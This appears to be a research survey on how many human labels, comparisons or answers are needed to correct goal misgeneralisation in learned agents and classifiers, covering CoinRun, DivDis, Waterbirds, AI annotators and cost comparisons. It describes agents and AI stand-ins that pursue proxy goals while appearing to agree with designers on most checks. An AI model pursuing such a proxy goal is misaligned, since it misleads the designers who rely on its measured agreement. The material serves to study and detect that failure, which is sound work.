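People's preferences depart from a reward in consistent ways. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study in which five volunteers compared clips of a robot. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower reward, even though the interface displayed each clip's total reward, because high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. A majority vote would make this answer more certain. The volunteers may be right if the written reward only approximates what the designers wanted.

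Mistakes also do more damage on some questions than on others. Kazantzidis and colleagues randomly changed 60% of the answers to comparisons in which the car stayed on the road in both clips. Their best method for safety, which also asks people for the reason behind each choice, got only slightly worse. When they corrupted comparisons in which the car did something unsafe in at least one clip, every method eventually failed. The same method partly withstood up to 10% wrong answers but failed beyond 15%. Mistakes also matter unequally when the goal is ambiguous. In CoinRun, a wrong label on an ordinary level gives the learner little information about which goal is right, while a wrong label on a level with a moved coin supports the proxy.

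Fatigue could also make errors dependent, because a tired annotator makes several mistakes in a row. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues name fatigue as a reason their independence assumption may fail, and leave models of individual users to future work. If reliability fell from 90% to 70% during a long session, each later answer would be worth about a quarter of an early one, which gives methods that need only a few answers another advantage.

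### How far simulated people flatter a method

Most query counts come from programs that answer according to a known reward, so it matters how closely human answers match theirs. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared agents trained on simulated answers with agents trained on human answers across seven datasets. The average score was 78.6 with simulated answers and 75.5 with human ones. Human answers led to slightly better scores for a hopping robot, but on one walking task they lowered the score from 108.1 to 90.8.

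*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also found only a small gap, using ratings from eight people, even though these people, unlike the simulated raters, often gave different scores to trajectories with similar rewards.

These results suggest that simulations overstate final performance by a few per cent on average and by much more on particular tasks. They don't measure how many extra answers people would have to give to close that gap. Even a small gap could take many more answers to close, particularly near the top of a learning curve. Using human answers instead of simulated ones may also reduce the advantage of choosing queries more than it reduces performance, as in Zhou and Biyik's study, where that advantage disappeared with crowd-sourced answers.

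Simulated people can also make a method look worse than it is. In the study by Trinh, Chen and Brown, the robot needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from real people than from simulated ones, even though 14% of the real people's moves in the grid and 8% in the driving game were suboptimal. The simulated people demonstrated moves in random places, while the real people probably chose informative ones. In a separate simulation, the robot judged when to stop with more than 95% accuracy until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

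### AI systems that answer for people

An AI system can answer questions far more cheaply than a person can. The study of long responses used language models in its annotation process and found their cost negligible compared with that of the human work. Oh and colleagues got all the labels in their preference-training experiments from AI. But an AI system's answers about what the designers meant are useful only if it agrees with the designers, and someone has to check whether it does.

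*How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) notes that it remains unclear how well language models can reproduce learners' subjective judgements of feedback, and it treats agreement with a group and agreement with an individual as separate questions. For an ambiguous goal, agreement with the individual matters more, because a model that predicts what most people would want may still be wrong about what these designers want.

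*PERSONAJUDGE* tries to imitate individual evaluators from their past judgements and spoken explanations. Each evaluator supplied 100 items per dataset, which took between 9 and 10 hours. In the time they spent on the explanations alone, they could have made about 500 further judgements. Asking people directly would be quicker for a project that needs fewer judgements than that from each person.

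Checking a stand-in also takes human answers. Measuring its rate of agreement with a person to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, requires 738 examples by Hoeffding's inequality, or more than 11 hours of labeling at 56 seconds each. Even a high rate of agreement may mean very little. If a proxy goal differs from the designers' goal on 2% of examples, an AI system that follows the proxy perfectly will agree with the designers on 98%. It would be wrong on about 15 of 738 random examples, and a developer who looked only at the rate would probably approve it.

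The 15 disagreements are much more informative than the rate because they would all be of the same kind. In CoinRun, each would be a level in which the coin had moved. A developer could discover the proxy by reading them, and one who can find such examples in advance could check the system with a handful.

Asking the AI system repeatedly can't replace this check. A majority vote over ten answers, like the one Merker and colleagues used, reduces random variation, but if the model misinterprets the task, all ten answers are likely to reflect that error, as with the annotator who misunderstood the instructions.

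AI annotators save the most human time when a learner needs thousands of answers and a person can check a small, well-chosen sample of them. When only two candidate goals remain, the example that would best test the AI annotator would also settle the goal, so the designer may as well answer the question directly.

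## Whether the count stays low with many candidate goals or a missing one

The lowest counts so far are one choice in CoinRun and one label on MNIST-CIFAR. In both cases the learner had two candidates, and one of them was right. In a harder problem, the data might fit twenty goals, or the learner might never generate the intended one. Extra candidates add few labels. A missing goal is worse, because the count can stay low while the learner settles on the wrong goal.

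### Choosing the best of k

Suppose a learner has k candidates, a person labels n random examples, and the learner keeps the candidate that gets the most of them right. Let d be the gap in true accuracy between the best candidate and the next best. The learner can choose wrongly only if its estimate for at least one candidate is off by d/2 or more. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of this is at most 2 exp(−nd²/2) for each candidate, and so at most 2k exp(−nd²/2) for all of them together. Setting this equal to δ, the acceptable chance of failure, gives

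n = 2 ln(2k/δ) / d², rounded up.

Lee and colleagues prove the same bound for choosing among the heads of DivDis. With δ at 5%, it gives these numbers of random labels:

| Candidates k | Gap of 30 points | Gap of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 877 |
| 20 | 149 | 1,337 |
| 1,000 | 236 | 2,120 |
| 1,000,000 | 389 | 3,501 |

Going from two candidates to a million multiplies the number of labels needed by four, while narrowing the gap from 30 points to 10 multiplies it by nine. Adding candidates can therefore require many more labels if one of them is nearly as good as the best. But choosing the runner-up then does little harm, and designers who would accept any candidate within d of the best can use the same formula whatever the real gap is.

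The bound is also far above the number of labels DivDis needed, partly because it has to hold for any pattern of mistakes. If one of two candidates is always right and the other is wrong on 30% of examples, a label on any one of those examples is enough to identify the right candidate, and nine randomly chosen examples have a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

Labelling only the examples on which two candidates disagree lowers the number further, because only those examples contribute to the difference in their accuracy. If the candidates disagree on half the examples and the overall gap is 30 points, the gap on the contested examples is 60 points, and the bound falls from 98 labels to 25. With yes/no labels, a 60-point gap means that one candidate is right on 80% of the contested examples and the other on 20%. A direct calculation then gives seven labels for 95% confidence. On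 MNIST-CIFAR, where the heads were more sharply separated than this and one chosen label was enough, Lee and colleagues found that random labelling worked with 32 labels.

Low counts are also possible with far more than two candidates. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, tested a method called CODA on 26 tasks, each with 9 to 240 trained classifiers to choose from. CODA combines all the classifiers' predictions into a provisional label for each example and uses these labels to estimate which mistakes each classifier tends to make. It then asks a person to label the example that should reveal most about which classifier is best, updates its estimates, and repeats. More than half the time, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a classifier within one percentage point of the best, and more than 80% of the time it needed fewer than 100. The bound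 for 200 candidates and a one-point gap would be about 180,000 random labels, but unlike CODA's results, the bound is a guarantee.

CODA did badly on two tasks. On CoLA, which involves judging whether sentences are grammatical, its cumulative accuracy loss relative to the best classifier over the first 100 labels was six times that of random sampling. At one point it selected a classifier that gave every sentence the same answer. Kay and colleagues attribute both failures to unbalanced classes combined with biased classifiers. An ambiguous goal could cause similar trouble. If 18 of 20 candidates follow the proxy, the provisional labels will mostly follow it too, and CODA will start out favouring the wrong candidates.

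When the candidates share a known structure, a few labels can separate millions of them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies systems in which a network turns inputs into symbols that must satisfy logical rules. Several assignments of symbols to inputs may satisfy the rules, and each label gives the right symbol for one kind of input. With r symbols and K possible one-to-one assignments, the learner needs at least log K / log r labels, rounded up, and never more than r. If the rules excluded nothing, ten digits would have 3,628,800 possible assignments, but seven to ten labels would identify the right one.

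The number of candidates can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a version of the bound that gives each candidate a prior probability before anyone looks at the data. A candidate with a prior of one in a thousand then takes about as many labels to confirm as one of a thousand equally likely candidates, even if the full list is much longer. A missing goal has a prior of zero, so no number of labels can confirm it.

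### Getting the intended goal onto the list

When Lee and colleagues trained DivDis with 20 heads on a simple problem, classifying points on a plane, the heads spanned the whole range of straight boundaries that fitted the labelled points.

It did less well when some features were harder to learn than others. In another test, each example is a collage of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and an object such as a car. Any one of the pictures is enough to predict the label in the labelled set, but the four vary independently in the unlabelled set. The table shows how accurately the best head classified each picture, where guessing would score 50%.

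| Picture | Two heads | Four heads | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Object | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Four heads did better than two, and Lee and colleagues call the right number crucial. But even with one head available for each picture, no head learned much about the object. If the designers had meant the object, even the best of the four heads would have been barely better than guessing. Larger images did not help (52.7% accuracy). An earlier method that trains 16 separate networks reached 58.4%.

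The most thorough study of this problem is *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, by Benoit, Jiang and colleagues. They assumed an oracle that always picks the best available candidate, so poor choices could not have caused the losses of up to 30 points at the wrong disambiguating share. Those losses must have come from worse candidates, and more labels for choosing among them would not have recovered the lost points.

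A longer list didn't help either. On the version of Waterbirds without exceptions, D-BAT's best classifier scored 57.1% whether the method produced two, three, four or five classifiers. D-BAT trains its classifiers one after another, so none of the later ones improved on the first two. The results for DivDis were similarly flat. More heads did improve results on the collages, but the collages contained four separate features for the extra heads to learn, while Waterbirds has one obvious proxy. More heads may help when there are more features to separate, but they don't seem to make up for an unsuitable network or unsuitable data.

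CoinRun could also have more goals than a learner has heads. A learner with two heads could find both proxies that Langosco and colleagues identified (moving right and valuing the end wall) and miss the coin. ACE did find the coin, but in a single experiment whose designers knew they were looking for it.

### Goals that are a matter of degree

Most work on goal misgeneralisation in reinforcement learning assumes two distinct goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, define the problem with one intended goal and one proxy. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, the goals that agents learned were less distinct. Each agent trained to reach one or two objects, then chose between two objects at a time from a set of 24, which combined four colours and six shapes. Brown and Young gave each object a score and predicted the agents' choices using the Bradley–Terry formula. In 89.7% of the held-out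 pairs, scores fitted to the other three-quarters correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

The agents therefore had fairly consistent but graded preferences. An agent trained on a red cross might strongly favour crosses and slightly favour red things. A learner whose only candidate goals are "seek crosses" and "seek red things" has no candidate that matches this agent. If the designers also care about both features to some degree, the learner has no candidate that matches their goal either.

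Brown and Young also found that goals from an early stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different object. A developer who lists candidate goals from only the most recent training data could therefore miss one the agent still has.

These preferences came from running the agents for 100 episodes on each of 276 pairs, so no human answers were needed or counted. Learning a designer's full ranking of the 24 objects would take at least 80 yes/no answers, because there are 24! possible rankings. If the designer's preference for each object is the sum of a colour score and a shape score, there are only ten scores to learn instead of 24.

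Continuous goals show especially clearly that the labels needed to choose a candidate are separate from the computation needed to generate it. Suppose a reward has eight weights and the learner tries ten values of each, which makes 100 million candidates. At a gap of 30 points, the bound is 492 random labels, only five times the bound for two candidates. But the learner has to generate and score 100 million rewards, and each extra weight multiplies that number by ten. Methods that learn the weights directly don't need this list, but they need far more than one answer. The best method in Park and Collins' simulation with eight outcomes needed 413.

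No published reinforcement-learning experiment appears to have counted the human labels needed to choose among more than two goals that the learner generated itself. The evidence that the count stays low with many candidates comes from classifiers.

### What more labels do when the goal is missing

The best-of-k bound depends on the gap in accuracy between candidates, not on how accurate they are. A learner needs 98 random labels to choose between candidates that are right 100% and 70% of the time, and the same number to choose between candidates that are right 70% and 40% of the time. In the second case, more labels only make the learner surer of a candidate that is wrong 30% of the time. The scores of Kay and colleagues have the same limitation, because they measure accuracy lost relative to the best classifier on the list. CODA could get a perfect score even if every classifier on the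 list relied on the background.

If the intended goal is missing from the candidates, a learner that allows for human error can treat correct answers as mistakes. Suppose the candidates are A and B, and the intended goal is neither, but it agrees with A on 70% of the examples where A and B differ. The person answers every question about these examples correctly. The learner assumes that answers are right 90% of the time and stops once one candidate is 99% probable, which requires three more answers for that candidate than for the other. On average it stops after about six answers, and 93% of the time it settles on A. A study that reported only the number of answers would make this look like a success, even though both candidates are wrong.

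Chosen questions can hide the problem completely. Benoit and colleagues analyse points on a plane whose labels fit either the intended vertical boundary or a horizontal one. They use a variant of DivDis that trains its classifiers in sequence, and assume the first finds the horizontal boundary. They prove that the second finds the vertical boundary if the two boundaries give different labels to half the unlabelled points. If the boundaries give different labels to all of them, the second classifier finds a diagonal boundary, because the mutual-information penalty pushes it to agree with the first on half the points.

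If the horizontal and diagonal boundaries are the only candidates, the intended goal is missing. The horizontal classifier is wrong on every unlabelled point and the diagonal one on half of them. By the bound, 36 random labels are enough to choose the diagonal classifier, and about half of those labels would also reveal its mistakes. But if the learner asks only about points where the two candidates disagree, the answers will never reveal a mistake by the diagonal classifier, however many the person answers, because it is wrong only on points where both candidates give the same wrong answer.

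### Testing the candidates on held-back labels

Supporters of diversification can reasonably reply that the learner can set aside some labelled examples, test its chosen candidate on them, and generate new candidates if the fit is poor. To catch mistakes that all the candidates share, the test examples should be sampled at random from the new setting, not chosen because the candidates disagree on them.

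How many labels this takes depends on how often the missing goal causes a mistake. If a correct candidate would make no mistakes at all, one mistake is enough to reject the chosen candidate. If even a correct candidate makes some ordinary mistakes, the learner has to detect a raised error rate. Let g be the increase caused by the missing goal. With the cut-off halfway between the two error rates, Hoeffding's inequality gives

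n = 2 ln(1/δ) / g²

for a chance of at most δ of rejecting a good candidate, and the same for accepting a bad one. With δ at 5%, the test requires:

| Extra mistakes caused by the missing goal | Labels if a correct candidate is never wrong | Labels if it makes ordinary mistakes too |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 67 |
| 20% | 14 | 150 |
| 10% | 29 | 600 |
| 2% | 149 | about 15,000 |

The last column overestimates the labels needed when ordinary mistakes are rare. For example, a sharper approximation gives about 1,500 labels to tell a 5% error rate from a 7% one. The learner also needs to know what error rate to expect from a correct candidate, which is hard to estimate with few labels.

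The 149 in the middle column is the number of labels passive supervision needs when 2% of examples are disambiguating. A mistake caused by a missing goal is a disambiguating example between the chosen candidate and the goal the designers meant. The learner can't find such examples by comparing candidates, because the intended goal isn't among them, so it has to wait for the examples to turn up at random. When conflicts are rare, a method that needed only one label to choose a goal may therefore need a hundred or more to check it. The check takes far fewer labels when a missing goal would cause frequent mistakes. For example, nine labels are enough to rule out a candidate that is wrong 30% of the time.

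Testing several rounds of candidates on the same labels adds little to the number of labels needed, as long as the learner finds out only whether each candidate passed. For an increase of 20 points, allowing for ten rounds raises that number from 150 to 265. If the learner also sees which examples a candidate got wrong and trains on them, their labels become training data, and the next test needs fresh labels.

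Training on those mistakes may still be the best use of them. In the example with points on a plane, a label on any point that the diagonal classifier gets wrong rules out that boundary, so the next candidate has to lie closer to the vertical. Generating more candidates from the same network and data is less promising, because extra classifiers added little on Waterbirds. Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each candidate a different architecture and pretraining, which might yield goals that a single network would not produce. They leave this to future work, and neither they nor Lee and colleagues measure how many labels it would take to keep testing and replacing candidates until one passes.

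## Comparing the three approaches on one budget

Random labelling mostly takes people's time. Learning from unlabelled data may need only one answer from a person, but it also needs data, computing and somebody to set it up. A designer therefore can't find the cheapest approach just by counting answers. The designer would have to test all the approaches on the same problem and put a price on everything they use.

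### Running the comparison

A fair experiment could follow these rules:

1. Start every method from the same trained agent, and take all its questions, levels and unlabelled observations from the same pool of situations.
2. Test every method on the same held-out set, which should contain ordinary situations as well as disambiguating ones.
3. Fix the threshold before running anything.
4. Charge each method for the labels that went into tuning it.
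5. Include a version of the active method that asks random questions.
6. Run each method many times, and report the runs that never reach the threshold.
7. Report results separately for options that are close together and options that are far apart.

In CoinRun, the pool might contain 10,000 levels, with the coin moved in 2% of them. The test set needs ordinary levels too, because a method could train the agent to pursue the coin while making it worse at dodging monsters.

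The threshold should lie between two reference scores. The lower is the score of a policy that ignores the coin, which was 55.50% in the test by Armstrong and colleagues. The upper is the score of an agent trained on the altered levels with the true reward. If that agent collected 95% of the coins, a threshold nine-tenths of the way from the lower score to the upper would be about 91%. Researchers who choose the threshold after seeing the results can pick one that favours their method.

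Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, show that tuning can greatly reduce the number of training labels needed. They tuned three settings of an image classifier and reached about 44% accuracy with 200 training labels, whereas an earlier study used 1,000 to reach similar accuracy. But their validation sets were five times the size of the starting set, so a run that starts with 50 labels, like their smallest runs on CIFAR-10, uses another 250 for tuning. That brings the total to 450 and reduces the saving from fivefold to just over twofold. The saving would be somewhat larger if the earlier study also used validation labels that it didn't count.

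The comparison needs a good random baseline. In *nnActive*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) trained more than 7,500 networks to outline organs and tumours in 3D medical scans. They compared random selection with five rules that pick blocks of a scan where the network is uncertain, using four datasets and three label budgets per dataset. All five rules beat ordinary random selection. But most of a scan is background, and a person can easily find the rough location of an organ. When about two-thirds of the random blocks came from in or around randomly chosen organs, none of the five rules reliably did better than random selection.

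The equivalent in CoinRun is to label random levels from a generator that can put the coin anywhere. This uses one piece of knowledge about the game, and perhaps half of the resulting levels can distinguish between the possible goals. If a querying method beats random labelling only when 2% of levels have a moved coin, changing the generator might have saved as many labels as the querying method did.

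Results in *nnActive* also varied by dataset. The querying rules helped with kidney tumours and the hippocampus, made little difference with the heart, and did worse than random selection on abdominal organs. On the abdominal organs, the rules probably kept selecting similar blocks, and the networks trained on those blocks sometimes missed the adrenal glands completely.

A designer can't find out which case applies by trying every method on the new task, because each method would need different labels, and collecting them all would use up the labels saved. In 2023, Lüth and colleagues named this the validation paradox. They address it by comparing methods in advance on development datasets, then testing the chosen settings on datasets not used to choose them. For ambiguous goals, researchers could choose every setting on CoinRun, then run the methods unchanged on Maze and on Keys and Chests.

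The 2023 study ran each experiment three times, and *nnActive* ran each of its experiments four times. So few runs are understandable when training takes a lot of compute, but they can't reliably detect occasional failures. A method that fails half the time still has a one in eight chance of succeeding in all three runs. Even after 20 successes in 20 runs, the failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

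The label count should also include failed runs. Suppose a method uses ten labels per attempt and finds the right goal in 80% of attempts. Checking the result with nine more labels will usually reveal a goal that is wrong on 30% of examples. Each attempt then takes 19 labels, so each success takes an average of 19/0.8, or about 24 labels. Averaging only over successful runs and leaving out the check would give ten.

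The last rule exists because a single score can hide large differences. In Park and Collins' simulation, the same method needed about 50 queries when the options were far apart and 413 on a mixed test set. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* describes a related problem in wildlife surveys, where one overall score hides performance on under-represented species. In CoinRun, researchers could group the test levels by how far the coin lies from the route of an agent that runs to the right.

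### Adding up the cost

The total cost of a method is

C = Σ pᵢ qᵢ,

where qᵢ is the quantity of input i and pᵢ is its price per unit. The inputs are labels, comparisons, demonstrations, unlabelled steps, hours of level design and hours of computing. A request for help can count as a one-step demonstration. Tuning labels go in with the other labels, and labels used only for the final test stay out.

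Researchers have long argued for measuring labeling effort this way. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) lists 2008 work by Settles and colleagues among the studies that challenged the assumption that every example takes the same effort to label. *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation* (Haertel, Ringger and colleagues, 2008) estimated the hours people would spend marking parts of speech in English text. By that estimate, active selection reached 96.5% accuracy in 77% fewer hours than random selection. A designer needs this kind of figure, which gives the time saved at a fixed level of performance.

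A faster tool can also save time, so a good experiment separates the tool's effect from the effect of asking better questions. *Cost-efficient Active Learning for Referring Image Segmentation and Grounding* (2026) does this for a task in which people outline objects in pictures and describe them. It plots performance against measured annotation cost and compares chosen pictures with random ones, using both a new annotation tool and the usual one. Choosing the pictures helped with both tools.

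How long a label takes can depend on the method. In *nnActive*, the querying rule with the best overall accuracy picked many blocks full of organs and tumours, which take much longer to outline than background. Ordinary random selection picked the fewest such blocks, so Lüth and colleagues consider it unclear how much effort the querying rules saved by comparison. They also measured how quickly accuracy improved with the amount of organ and tumour tissue a person had to outline, and ordinary random selection did well on that measure. Mutual-information querying needed 41% fewer answers in Park and Collins' simulation, but it would save no time if each answer took 1.7 times as long.

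More computing can reduce the number of labels needed. In both studies by Lüth and colleagues, learners sometimes chose better when they asked for fewer labels at a time, but they then had to retrain more often. Suppose each retraining costs $2, and a learner needs 100 labels if it retrains after every label but 120 if it retrains after every ten. Retraining costs $200 in the first case and $24 in the second. The extra $176 saves 20 labels, so it is worth spending only if a label costs more than $8.80.

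Researchers can plot test-set performance against total cost, with one curve for each method. A method with high set-up costs starts further to the right. *To Label or Not to Label* (Machnio and Nielsen, 2025) summarises learning curves with four numbers that can predict the rest of a curve from its early part. Such predictions may be less reliable for an ambiguous goal, because an agent's performance can stay near the baseline, then jump when one answer settles the goal. A second plot showing the share of runs that have passed the threshold at each cost would help.

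### Over what range of prices each method wins

Label prices differ so much between projects that a single total isn't very useful. A study can report the range of label prices over which each method is cheapest. In an invented example, three methods reach the same threshold. Random labelling needs 150 labels and $5 in other costs, active querying needs 15 labels and $50, and the method that starts with unlabelled data needs 5 labels and $200.

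| Price of a label | Random labelling | Active querying | Unlabelled data first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $20 | $51.50 | $200.50 |
| $1 | $155 | $65 | $205 |
| $50 | $7,505 | $800 | $450 |

Random labelling and active querying cost the same at about 33 cents per label, when 135 labels cost $45. Active querying and the unlabelled route cost the same at $15 per label, when ten labels cost $150. So random labelling is cheapest below 33 cents per label, active querying between 33 cents and $15, and the unlabelled route above $15.

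These limits should have a margin of error. If active querying needs 10 to 30 labels depending on the run, the lower limit ranges only from 32 to 38 cents, but the upper limit could range from $6 to $30 because the methods on either side of it need similar numbers of labels.

Only the ratios between prices affect the ranking, since doubling every price doubles every total. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) finds the same dependence on ratios when a cheap rater shares the work with an expensive one. Combining them helps less as the cheap rater's price approaches the expensive rater's, or as the cheap rater's error grows.

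### The CoinRun experiments side by side

Three CoinRun experiments each tested a different remedy for the same failure. Langosco and colleagues randomised some of the training levels, Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask for help, and Armstrong and colleagues used ACE.

| Approach | Human input | Unlabelled experience | Further training | Result with moved coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin moved in 2% of training levels | No answers; time spent changing the generator unknown | None | None, because the moved coins are part of the original training | Much less goal misgeneralisation |
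| Mentor requests | None, because a trained agent plays the expert; time a person would need unknown | None | None for the agent, but the expert trains on levels with moved coins | Higher average return than without help |
| ACE agent | One choice between two images; developers' time unknown | At most 2,500 timesteps, from 50 levels | 100,000 timesteps, plus an unknown amount of computing for ACE itself | Coin collected in 71.70% of levels, against 59.13% for the standard agent |

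The largest gap in the table is human time, which is missing from every row. Without it, nobody can calculate the total cost of any of the three approaches.

The results can't be ranked either. Langosco and colleagues count how often an agent misses the coin but reaches the end of the level. An agent can also die before reaching the coin or the end, so a misgeneralisation rate of 20% could mean that it collected 80% of the coins or far fewer. Trinh and colleagues report the average return. An episode earns either 10 or 0, so dividing the average by 10 gives the share of levels in which the agent got the coin, which is what Armstrong and colleagues report. But Trinh and colleagues measure the agent and the expert playing together, so their score also depends on the expert's skill at getting past hazards.

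The baselines also differ. One is an agent that cannot see the coin, another is the same agent without help, and the third is a policy that moves right at random. Trinh and colleagues tested on 1,000 levels and Armstrong and colleagues on a separate set of 50,000, and the papers do not establish that the two sets were equally difficult.

The cost of mentor requests depends on how long the agent is in use. The ACE agent's designers answer one question before deployment, whereas an agent that asks for help on 5% of timesteps makes ten requests in every 200-step episode. In this experiment, the agent never learned from the answers. If a person took 1.66 seconds per request, as for a quick label in Car Racing, and earned $15 an hour, each episode would cost about 7 cents. A one-off method costing $200 would become cheaper after about 2,900 episodes. A comparison that includes help requests therefore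 has to state how many episodes it covers.

ACE processed no more than 2,500 moments of play in the altered levels, which limits how much labelling it can have saved. At the same 1.66 seconds each, a person could have labelled all of them in 69 minutes, for about $17. Those labels might not have been enough to train a good reward, since an agent may reach few coins in its first 50 steps. Labelling them all would be the natural passive baseline for this experiment, but nobody appears to have tried it. An agent that received the true reward during the same 100,000 timesteps would supply the upper reference score.

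### When four labels replace 128

The experiments on image classification allow a more definite calculation. On the version of Waterbirds without exceptions, DivDis did better with 4 labels than two alternatives did with 128. Treating this as a tie, the route through unlabelled data is cheaper only if

extra cost of collecting and processing the unlabelled data < 124 × price of a label.

The right-hand side depends on who supplies the labels. The last row below uses an assumed rate for a specialist, and the two rows above it use a wage of $15 an hour and labelling times measured in other tasks.

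| Source of the labels | Price of one label | Price of 124 labels |
|---|---|---|
| A program | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| A person, 1.66 seconds each | 0.7 cents | $0.86 |
| A person, 57 seconds each | 24 cents | $29 |
| A specialist, 5 minutes each at $200 an hour | $16.67 | $2,067 |

Lee and colleagues estimate that a DivDis training step takes about twice as much computing as an ordinary one, because the network processes a batch of unlabelled images alongside each labelled batch. If ordinary training costs $1, DivDis adds about another $1, which is more than the 86 cents in the second row but negligible compared with the specialist's $2,067.

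Other methods that use unlabelled data can take much more computing. In the 2023 study by Lüth and colleagues, a method that trains on labelled and unlabelled images together took about 80 times as long as ordinary training. It clearly improved accuracy only on the two simpler datasets, the kind researchers usually use to develop such methods. If ordinary training costs $1, the extra $79 would be too much in every row except the specialist's.

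The images may also cost money. If the method needs 1,000 of them, the budget in the third row allows about 3 cents per image before computing costs, and the specialist's row allows about $2. Some tasks use far more images. Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images on which Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis, includes 600,030 unlabelled ones. If 4 labels replaced 128 there too, the specialist's budget would allow a third of a cent per image. That could still be enough, since the images are small patches of larger pictures that a hospital may already have.

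The figure of 124 could be too high or too low. It could be too low because DivDis did better than the alternatives, which would have needed more than 128 labels to match it, if they could match it at all. One alternative also needed a set with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background, so someone had to judge both. That makes 256 judgements and raises the saving to 252.

However, any labels that only DivDis needs for tuning or checking reduce the saving. If developers used 100 labels to choose the weights on its penalties and the alternatives needed none, the saving would fall to 24 labels. At the specialist's rate, the unlabelled route's other costs could then be up to $400 higher before it stopped being cheaper overall. At 57 seconds a label, that margin would be only about $6.

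### Free labels and expensive ones

When a program computes the reward, as in CoinRun, the right-hand side of the inequality is close to zero and passive supervision is usually cheapest. One exception is when the developer has no way to produce disambiguating levels, because then even free labels don't help. Another is when the program is wrong on exactly those levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume doesn't happen. To rule that out, someone has to check the reward, which adds to the cost of design. If the check takes a programmer two hours at $100 an hour, it adds $200, however many labels the agent uses.

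The ACE experiment is of interest for tasks that have no such program, and CoinRun is only a stand-in for them. A study that uses a game as a stand-in should count the effort a person would need to judge each episode. Otherwise, the method that appears to need the least human effort in the experiment may need the most in the application.

When every label needs an expert, as with medical scans, the ranking can reverse. In 2023, Lüth and colleagues concluded that active querying is likely to be worthwhile when labels are expensive and computing and engineering are cheap. They also expect a large benefit when some classes matter far out of proportion to their frequency. Disambiguating examples are an extreme case, since they may be 2% of the data and still determine which goal the agent learns.

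The unlabelled route saves money only if the labels it avoids would cost more than the observations it needs. Suppose a robot takes five hours to gather 1,000 observations in a new kitchen, supervised by someone paid $20 an hour. The data costs $100, so if the route saves 124 labels, it is cheaper only when a label costs more than 81 cents. Labelling random examples is the better choice if a householder can tell in a few seconds whether the robot did the right thing. If only a safety engineer can judge, and needs five minutes for each example, the robot should gather its observations first.
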